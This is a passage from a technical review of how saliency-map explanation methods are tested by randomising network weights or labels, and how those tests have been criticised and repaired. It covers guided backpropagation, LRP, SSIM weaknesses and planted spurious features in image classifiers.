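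Σᵢ ReLU(vᵢ) · wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ·y > 0.

With many filters, this sum is close to N times the average term. The weights vᵢ and wᵢ are independent, so we can average them separately. The average of ReLU(vᵢ) is positive, c/√(2π) or about 0.4c. The filters that respond all have a positive component along y, and their components perpendicular to y cancel on average, which leaves a vector in the direction of y. The signal is thus a scaled copy of the patch, and the overlapping copies add up to roughly the whole picture. The choice of class makes no difference because the weights for every class have the same distribution.

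The ordinary gradient has vᵢ instead of ReLU(vᵢ). The average of vᵢ is 0, so the copies cancel and only noise remains. This is why the gradient of an untrained network looks like static while guided backpropagation shows a cat.

The argument holds only if there are enough filters for the averages to be accurate, and the number needed grows with the size of the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In practice, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a recognisable picture. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, each covering the entire image, produced only noise. Even with 70,000 units and a smaller image, such a network gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

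The theorem assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained ones. Nie and colleagues argue that trained convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation then recovers the rest. They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. Randomising only the fully connected layers left the map almost the same as for the fully trained network, while randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred it. This agrees with the corrected result of the weight-randomisation test.

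They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked the same to a person, but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed, even though the network's answer was now wrong.

### Rules that lose the later layers

In the 2018 study, only guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed outright. Sixt and colleagues tested a wider range of methods that change the backward pass and found that most also fail, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

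The outcome for LRP depends on the rule. The ε-rule hands relevance down along positive and negative contributions alike. The z⁺-rule uses only the positive ones:

share of unit i = Rₖ · [aᵢwᵢₖ]⁺ / Σₕ [aₕwₕₖ]⁺,

where [ ]⁺ turns negative values into 0. Two other methods, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, also use this rule.

For a given image, one can write all the shares between two neighbouring layers as a matrix Z without negative entries. If Rₙ is the relevance at the output, the saliency map is

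R₀ = Z₁Z₂…Zₙ Rₙ,

where Z₁ belongs to the layer next to the image. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of a long sequence of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, apart from a few exceptional cases. A matrix of rank 1 has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, and it turns any vector v into a multiple of c:

Cv = (γ·v)c.

The layers near the output can then change only the factor γ·v. Researchers normalise a saliency map before displaying it, so the picture is always c or −c.

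The convergence has a geometric reason. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another matrix without negative entries mixes these columns in non-negative proportions, so the new columns lie inside that cone. The cone they span becomes narrower with each further layer.

An example with two units per layer shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. If all the relevance starts on the left, the left unit's share is 0.667 after one layer, then 0.556, 0.519 and 0.506. If it all starts on the right, the left unit's share after four layers is 0.494, so the relevance ends up spread almost evenly regardless of where it began.

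To measure the effect in real networks, Sixt and colleagues placed two random relevance vectors at an upper layer, propagated both down through the network with the same rule, and computed the cosine of the angle between the results, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, the LRP rule equivalent to gradient times input, and a less common LRP setting that converged less strongly on VGG-16. In a network of only six layers, the median cosine for the z⁺-rule was above 0.999999.

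As a result, these maps hardly depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues also compared the maps for the correct class and a random class. The SSIM between the two was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that the missing negative contributions cause the failure. Its rule lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as they pass down through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues changed the rule to keep them separate, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its extra ReLU means that the backward pass is no longer a product of matrices.

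A mixed form of LRP, which applies the z⁺-rule only in the convolutional layers, partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, its maps changed under randomisation, but mainly in how bright each region was, while the fine detail within the regions stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained.

Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that some applications can tolerate the defect. A doctor using a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans may need only local signs of damage, and a scan usually contains no evidence for a competing class. They suspect that the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard image collections show one kind of object per picture, so nobody saw that the map for another class would have been the same.

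### Random weights as a special kind of change

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, explain both guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule by the same mechanism. Both methods filter out negative terms during the backward pass, and Zheng and colleagues show that this brings the result at each layer closer to the direction of the layer's input. The match is closer still when the signal arriving from above already resembles the layer's values, so the resemblance grows from layer to layer until the map resembles the image.

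Their proof for a single random layer works for any weight distribution with no preferred direction, not only a normal one. They tested this on VGG-16 with weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which has no preferred direction but is not normal. The maps matched the image about as well as with normal weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which do favour some directions, gave a much poorer match.

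They then set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. In the fully connected layers they kept the connections from only 0.25 per cent of the inputs, and in the convolutional filters they kept only the first row and column. The maps lost far more of their content than they had under randomisation. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the matrix argument, which they read as implying that no change to the upper layers can matter. The conflict may be smaller than they suggest, because Sixt and colleagues found that convergence across the whole image is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

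The experiment shows that these methods, despite failing the test, meet the dependence criterion in its weakest form, since some changes to the upper layers alter their maps. But randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned as thoroughly as deleting connections does, so a map that looks the same afterwards can't explain what was learned in those layers.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each of several objects in a photograph, so it has more outputs to explain than a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three detectors trained on the COCO collection of everyday scenes: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. They used guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to explain both the class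 of an object and the coordinates of its box.

They judged the fully randomised detector's maps for 15 images by eye, using six criteria. A map gained a point if, for example, its texture had changed or it highlighted more than one object, and it lost a point if it looked like the output of an edge detector or showed artefacts such as a checkerboard. The highest possible score was 7, including one extra point for any success.

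| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with or without SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method, and they call EfficientDet-D0 the most interpretable of the three detectors. But their own account of guided backpropagation suggests a simpler reason for the method's high score on EfficientDet-D0. This detector has no ReLUs, so the rule that distinguishes guided backpropagation from the ordinary gradient never applies, and the two methods become identical. The score is therefore little evidence of whether newer detectors are easier to explain.

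The pass mark is also unclear. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that all the methods pass, judging by SSIM and the visible changes, but in their conclusion they say that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass. For Faster R-CNN with guided backpropagation, SSIM was high because the maps contained a checkerboard artefact that persisted under randomisation, although it shifted across the image.

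### Newer methods and models

The test has become a routine check on new explanation methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that looks for a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's response. Its masks can resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, the masks from the trained model and from one with fully random weights had a correlation of only 0.278, and the selected areas overlapped by 4 per cent of their combined area. An edge detector would have given identical masks for both models, so this method does depend on the weights.

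Other new methods still fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation that first splits the network into two simpler parts. SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of about 0.99 with the originals after the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 were randomised.

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) applied cascading randomisation to one, ViT-B/16, and reports that maps from the Grad-ECLIP method changed visibly. The change was judged by eye, which was a poor guide for integrated gradients in 2018.

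High similarity scores can also be misleading. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own saliency maps. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between its old and new maps was 0.963, but the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine was high because both maps were smooth and non-negative, so as vectors they pointed in roughly the same direction whichever patches they highlighted. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth and non-negative, which may be why they scored so high on SSIM in 2018. For integrated gradients, the cosine fell to 0.628, the largest change among the methods compared.

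*GNN-VIEW* (2026) extends the test from photographs to weather forecasting, using a network similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast. It randomises the weights with five different seeds. Unlike the 2018 design, it compares the explanations with the input as well as with each other, to directly detect maps that merely copy the input. In forecasts of Hurricane Laura and 100 other cases, integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well and were similarly sensitive to the weights.

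*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the backward passes that produce saliency maps, whereas the studies above all compare the finished maps. It describes the gradient and a family of LRP rules as distributions over paths from the output back to the input, and measures the distance between the distributions for the trained and the randomised network. Under cascading randomisation, as used in 2018, this distance distinguished the two networks even where their saliency maps looked alike. The paths had changed along with the weights, and the difference disappeared only when the method added them up into one score per pixel.

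## What the weight-randomisation test can and cannot show

Critics of the weight-randomisation test accept its principle that an explanation should depend on what the network has learned. But they have found other reasons why two maps may look alike, and reasons unrelated to learning why they may differ. The test's result depends heavily on the experimenter's choices, such as whether to keep the minus signs in the maps.

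### Signs and black pixels

In an early workshop version of their study, Adebayo and colleagues listed integrated gradients among the methods that hardly respond to randomisation. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied in *A Note about* (2018). They traced the result to the workshop paper's use of absolute scores and its inclusion of every pixel. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black. With a black reference input, these pixels all score 0 whatever the weights are, and the shared zeros alone push the rank correlation of absolute scores close to 1.

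Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. The remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the input, because the pixels of a digit differ in brightness. Multiplying the digits by purely random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, so one would expect a plateau at about 0.4 once the gradient has become random.

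The pictures changed too when Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative scores separately. The trained network's map highlighted whole strokes of a digit, while the randomised network's map broke them up. Parts of an "8" also flipped from positive to negative. The sum of the scores, which equals the difference in output between the digit and the black image, approached 0 under randomisation. An ordinary saliency map does not show that change because software rescales every map to the same range before displaying it.

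The signed scores from integrated gradients pass the test, but the usual picture of them may not. The final version of the study by Adebayo and colleagues, published four months after Sundararajan and Taly's reply, no longer lists the method as a plain failure, but it warns that an analyst could still mistake the map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display of such maps needs more work. They claim only that the experiment on MNIST had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy.

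### Images and text

One can test the effect of the input directly by removing the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ from integrated gradients, which leaves only the average gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) reports this test for an Inception network under cascading randomisation. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was almost half that of the full method.

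They then tested BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Here both variants changed at once, and the median cosine similarity between old and new explanations was close to zero. BERT represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores of these numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in this sum, so the multiplication leaves no outline.

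Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that these explanations are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also computed rank correlations, which were close to zero after randomisation for both. Their advice to compute an explanation with and without the multiplier still holds, because the comparison shows how much of the explanation comes from the input alone.

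### The choice of task

An MNIST picture contains nothing but a digit. A random network responds to the digit as well, so accurate maps for the trained and the random network might both show it, and their similarity would not count against the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, develop this objection with a causal graph. It has four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice M between a trained and a random network, and the saliency map S. The arrows run from cause to effect:

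T → M, T → X, M → S, X → S.

The task influences the map in two ways, through the network trained on it and through the images that belong to it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore call the task a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of M on S. Their remedy is to measure the effect for each task separately and take a weighted average:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x),

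where Mₜ is the network trained on task t and M′ is the random one.

To apply the formula, they added a second task for MNIST. They deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability ½ and trained a network to tell whether the picture was complete. If the two tasks are equally likely, a complete digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3, because half of the new task's pictures are incomplete. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the trained and the random network was about zero on the ordinary task but clearly visible on the new one, so Λ is not zero and the method passes.

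In another task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

Yona and Greenfeld also paired small ImageNet photographs. Each pair had one object from a first list, which included espresso and banana, and one from a second list, which included wok and baboon, in random positions. The correct label was always the object from the first list. A ResNet-18 classifier trained further on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For a picture of an espresso beside a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso when applied to this classifier. They highlighted both halves when applied to a random network or to the same ResNet-18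 before the extra training.

"Confounding" is probably too strong a word for the problem, because Adebayo and colleagues gave both networks the same image X, which blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. The remaining objection is that each task has a different trained network, so a result from one task may not carry over to another.

The new tasks also do not address Sixt and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation is sensitive to a network's early layers but not to its later ones. A random network differs from a trained one in all its layers, so a difference between their maps could come from the early layers alone. Yona and Greenfeld do show that guided backpropagation meets the weak form of the dependence criterion, and they conclude that if both methods pass, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

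### Occlusion tests reverse the ranking

An occlusion test alters the image, not the network. The experimenter covers the regions that a saliency map marks as most important and measures how far the class score falls. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, using pretrained classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The weight-randomisation test ranks these methods in roughly the opposite order.

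Zheng and colleagues argue that both results occur because guided backpropagation and similar methods tend to reproduce the input. On their account, these maps show which information from the image the network uses in its decision, not how important each pixel is. Covering that information changes the prediction, while randomising the weights hardly affects how the backward pass recovers it.

Neither test is an unbiased way to compare explanation methods. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces implausible images and that different ways of covering a region give different results. They also point out that occlusion examines the trained network, whereas randomisation examines one that nobody would use. Their comparison doesn't include an edge detector, which might also do well on the occlusion test, since blurring removes the same sharp detail that an edge detector marks.

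The conflict has since appeared in a vision transformer. *qZACH-ViT* reports that two methods did well in image-perturbation tests, but that their maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of almost 1. One of them was RISE, which estimates importance by covering random parts of the image. The overlap between the patches ranked most important did fall, so part of the apparent failure again came from the measure. The paper treats the good perturbation results with caution.

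### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the way experimenters measure similarity. SSIM compares two maps, A and B, patch by patch. For one patch it equals

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average scores in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance σ_AB is positive if the same pixels tend to be bright in both maps. It is the only term that depends on whether individual pixels match. When it is 0, the right-hand factor shrinks to

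C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

which is tiny unless the patch is almost uniform. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, no map can be expected to do better than one with zero covariance. Pure noise meets that condition, although it contains no information about the model.

Suppose, for example, that scores run from 0 to 1, that C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009, which are common choices for this range, and that every patch has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04. The left-hand factor is then 1. For an explainer that returns fresh noise each time, the covariance is 0 and SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. For a method whose maps keep a correlation of 0.5 after randomisation, the covariance is 0.02 and SSIM is 0.0409/0.0809, or about 0.51. If lower SSIM counts as better, the noise explainer ranks well above the other method.

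Other measures have the same weakness. Noise has an expected rank correlation of 0, the best possible value if negative correlations are excluded. Binder and colleagues also considered the mean squared difference between two maps, after scaling each so that its average squared score is 1. The expected difference between unrelated maps with a mean of zero is then 2, and the gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value in their experiments. Earlier research had found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain why these methods do well on the test.

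Unlike a random explainer, the gradient always returns the same map for a given network and image. But the map can be so sensitive to the weights that even a slight, irrelevant change to them might scramble it. Low similarity after randomisation therefore shows that the weights affect the map, but gives little indication of how well the map reflects what the network has learned.

Whether a method with little noise passes the test can also depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, the SplitLRP maps looked unchanged after randomisation when compared by rank correlation and HOG, but their SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. The paper cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and uses the test only to complement other evidence.

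### What survives in a randomised network

Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so for most of the procedure the early layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

f(x) = g(φ(x), θ_R),

where φ stands for the early layers and g for the later ones, whose weights θ_R are random. They argue that a faithful explanation should then keep some of its features.

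If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on that pixel, whatever g is. The pixel should then score about 0 both before and after g is randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 as φ, randomised the rest five times and computed LRP maps. Each time, the maps marked lake surfaces and grass as irrelevant and highlighted hats, the outline of a fish and a golf ball. An explanation of φ's output alone, with no classifier on top, divided the images in much the same way.

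Large activations tend to survive as well. Suppose that one group of units has values at least K times as large as those of another group, and that both feed a unit with random weights from a normal distribution with mean 0. When the contributions of the large values add up to a positive number, the probability that the small values contribute at least as much is no more than

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ), with γ = √(number of small values / number of large values).

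For one value of 10 and one value of 1, this probability is 3.2 per cent. With nine small values for each large one, it is still 9.3 per cent. Large activations in the last trained layer are therefore likely to dominate the layers after it, whatever the random weights are. Binder and colleagues proved this for a single unit, and activation levels from three trained networks also gave low probabilities.

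Skip connections also add stability in networks such as ResNet. They carry values past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer alters only part of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, and only in the part that had passed through the random weights. A completely new map would have misrepresented the network.

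This last point applies best to randomising a single layer. The cascading version randomises the output layer first, which makes the predictions worthless from the first step. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell to about 0.001, the level of guessing. The object in the photograph may still cause the largest activations, but whether a given part of it counts for or against a class is now random. A faithful map should therefore keep roughly the same bright regions but lose its pattern of signs, as integrated gradients maps do.

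Activations that survive randomisation do not account for every failed test. Sixt and colleagues found that the z⁺-rule of LRP gives almost the same map for different classes even in a fully trained network, which counts against the rule whatever one thinks of the randomisation test.

### Attempts to repair the test

Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at pixels that the early layers respond to, and excluding whatever passes through a skip connection. They concede that such corrections are hard to define in general and would have to be adapted to each architecture, whereas the original test works on any network.

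*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two more general repairs, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test, another name for the weight-randomisation test. The 2024 study follows up on the 2023 paper and tests both repairs at length.

#### Averaging out the noise

Smooth MPRT removes noise from the maps before comparing them:

1. Make N copies of the image and add a little random noise to each.
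2. Compute a saliency map for every copy with the trained network, and average the maps.
3. Do the same with the randomised network.
4. Compare the two averages with SSIM.

Hedström and colleagues tried up to 300 copies and found little change beyond 50. With 50 copies, the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose a lot, while those of guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule barely changed. So noise had lowered the gradient's scores and made it look better on the test, as Binder and colleagues had argued. But the largest gap between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this estimate, noise accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

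The averaging has drawbacks. It needs at least 50 times as many maps, and it makes the gradient almost indistinguishable from SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues add that noise is arguably a property of a method, so removing it may misrepresent how the method will perform in use.

#### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins by size, finds the share pᵢ of pixels in each bin and computes the entropy

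ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. The result of the test is the relative increase after randomising the whole network:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map should become more disordered. If 90 per cent of the pixels fall into one bin and 10 per cent into another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomisation then spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.386, a relative increase of about 3.3. An explainer that returns the same kind of noise for both networks gets a result near 0, so it loses the advantage it has under SSIM.

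The bins don't record where the pixels are. If randomising the weights moved all of a map's highlights from a wolf's ears to the snow without changing their values, the entropy would stay the same and the result would be 0, even though the explanation had changed completely. Efficient MPRT therefore doesn't measure dependence on the weights, and a low result doesn't show that a method is independent of them.

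Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten methods and to random attributions, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small network, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. No method was best in every setting. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 results. Random attributions consistently scored lower than under the original test, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε-rule of LRP did slightly worse than random attributions.

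#### Starting with the early layers

Both repairs are meant to avoid the problem of trained early layers. Efficient MPRT uses only the fully random network, and Smooth MPRT randomises from the input upwards. Hedström and colleagues also compared the two directions under the original test. Accuracy collapsed after the first randomised layer either way, but SSIM fell faster for every method when randomisation began near the input. Even guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, which had seemed almost unaffected, changed. The ranking of the methods shifted only slightly.

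However, the new order shows only that the maps depend on the early layers, which the corrected 2018 results had already suggested for guided backpropagation. The criticism of these methods concerns the later layers, where the network combines the features it has detected into a decision for one class. Once the early layers are random, a change in the map cannot show whether the method takes account of the later ones.

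#### Are the repaired tests more reliable?

Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by disturbing the images or the weights and running each test again. A reliable test's results and rankings should barely change after a minor disturbance and change clearly after a severe one. They combined these requirements into a score from 0 to 1, and the table gives each test's average score over four groups of explanation methods.

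| Data and network | Original | Smooth | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A repaired test came first in all 16 individual comparisons, but often by less than the variation between repeated runs. The clearest gain was for Efficient MPRT on MNIST. On ImageNet, neither repair improved the average by more than 0.02.

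#### Changing the explanation instead

Researchers can also keep the test and change the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient times input and LRP. It introduces competition between labels by taking account of the gradients for all of them, not just the chosen one, and setting the scores of irrelevant pixels to zero. With this change, both methods pass. The paper suggests that the maps may also be better, but passing the test can't establish that, since a method's maps can change more when the weights are randomised without being more accurate.

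### A yes-or-no check

The critics still agree with the main idea of the 2018 study. Yona and Greenfeld say that nobody should debug a model with a method that is independent of it. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour and, with it, the explanation. They think the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but that if two methods pass, a larger change in one method's maps doesn't mean that method is better.

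In 2026, Sarpong and Commey set a stricter requirement, that an attribution must change substantially under randomisation. They call this necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. The dispute is over how much change counts as substantial. If part of the network's behaviour survives randomisation, a faithful map may change only moderately, and the right amount depends on the network, the task and the layers involved.

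Without that word, the test excludes very little. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods they tested, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree and therefore passed. A procedure that never uses the model, such as an edge detector, would still fail.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* called for subtler checks that damage the network less. The task with digits and added shapes is one example. Both networks in this task work well, and the experimenter knows which object each must use, so a map that highlights the wrong object is an error whether or not the map has changed.

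## Dependence on the training data

For a fixed model, training data can matter to an explanation only through the weights. The data D determine the weights θ, which determine the function f_θ (D → θ → f_θ), and an explanation method that takes θ and an input x doesn't use D. For example, fitting a straight line to the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) gives y = 2x, and leaving out the middle point gives the same line. The explanation of this model should also stay the same, even though the training data have changed.

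A dependence test based on data therefore has to change the data enough to change the model. But answering a question about the data themselves, such as which training examples were responsible for an output, requires the training data D as well as the weights θ. Some methods also take data as a separate input, so their explanations can change while the model stays the same.

### Shuffling the labels

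For the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on the true labels and a second network of the same design on labels shuffled among the training images. They trained the second network until it got more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels right. They then applied each explanation method to both networks, using the same test images, and compared the maps.

After the shuffling, an image has no systematic relation to its label, so the second network can only memorise the training labels and does no better than guessing on new images. But unlike a network with random weights, it has gone through full training. The table compares its maps for MNIST digits with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

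| Method | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | changed, with the highlighted area more broken up |
| Guided backpropagation | changed visibly, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | changed mainly in sign, with the digit's shape still clear |

The results on Fashion MNIST were similar, although the shape of the input was more prominent in the MNIST maps.

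If a method's maps stay the same in this test, they cannot explain how images relate to labels, such as how a CT scan relates to the correct diagnosis in Adebayo and colleagues' example.

A changed map is weaker evidence, because two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starts also tend to give different maps. The experimenter needs such a pair to know how much change to expect. Some similarity is also legitimate, as in the weight-randomisation test. Even a measurable change may not help a user. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that people may in practice just look at the map, in which case even a perfect measure would not be enough.

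A more drastic change is to train on different pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, explained Fashion MNIST images with a network trained on Fashion MNIST and with one trained on handwritten digits. For the gradient, the maps from the two networks had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. For guided backpropagation the figures were 0.81 and 0.51, so the two rankings of the pixels partly agreed even though the second network had not been trained on pictures of clothing.

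### Planting a fault in the data

Training on shuffled labels ruins a model completely, but the faults people look for in practice usually leave it working. An experimenter who plants such a fault knows what the model has wrongly learned and what a good explanation should show.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them, and for 97 per cent it gave the label of the animal paired with that background, which confirms that it had learned the backgrounds.

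Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 methods for 190 images with two versions of an ideal map. One version spread all the relevance evenly over the background. The other weighted the background by the map that the same method gave for the background alone. SSIM with the weighted version ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and they concluded that the methods can diagnose this fault. With the even version, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. One of these two had the highest score on the weighted version, 0.98.

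The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The weighted ideal map comes from the method under test, so even an edge detector would match it well everywhere except around the animal. The scores also come only from the faulty network, and showing that a map responds to the fault requires comparing it with a sound network's map for the same picture.

In a second experiment, they flipped 10 per cent of the training labels. For training images, they compared the map from a network trained with the image's correct label to the map from one trained with the wrong label. SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would be of little use for finding mislabelled images. This may not be a defect of the methods, because an accurate explanation should hardly change if the wrong label hardly changes what the network computes for that image.

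The study also asked 54 participants to play quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend selling the classifier. The table gives the median ratings.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained with misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
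| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the classifier with wrong labels overwhelmingly because of its predictions, not the maps. For the classifier with misleading backgrounds, most noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended it.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The experimenters knew which part of the picture to check, but someone who receives a trained model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore asked whether explanations reveal a fault that the user does not suspect. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of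 one class.

A network counted as faulty if adding this signal to an image from another class made it switch to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time. It counted as sound if that happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class. They then used SSIM to measure:

- known-signal detection: how closely the faulty network's map for an image with the signal matches an ideal map that marks only the signal;
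- cause for concern: how similar the maps of the faulty and the sound network are for an ordinary image, where high similarity means that the user gets no warning;
- false alarm: how similar the two networks' maps are for an image with the signal, where high similarity means that the sound network looks faulty too.

These are the results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task:

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
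|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Guided backpropagation was the best at marking a known tag, although it does badly when the weights are randomised. It marked the tag well because it tends to redraw whatever is in the picture. The false-alarm column shows that it does so whether or not the network uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network relied on the blur.

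Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a signal that the user doesn't know about. The results for guided backpropagation support this directly. For the other methods, similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 are weak by the study's scale, so the two networks' maps looked different on ordinary images. But a user with only one network has no second set of maps to compare, and separate training runs would produce some of the difference anyway.

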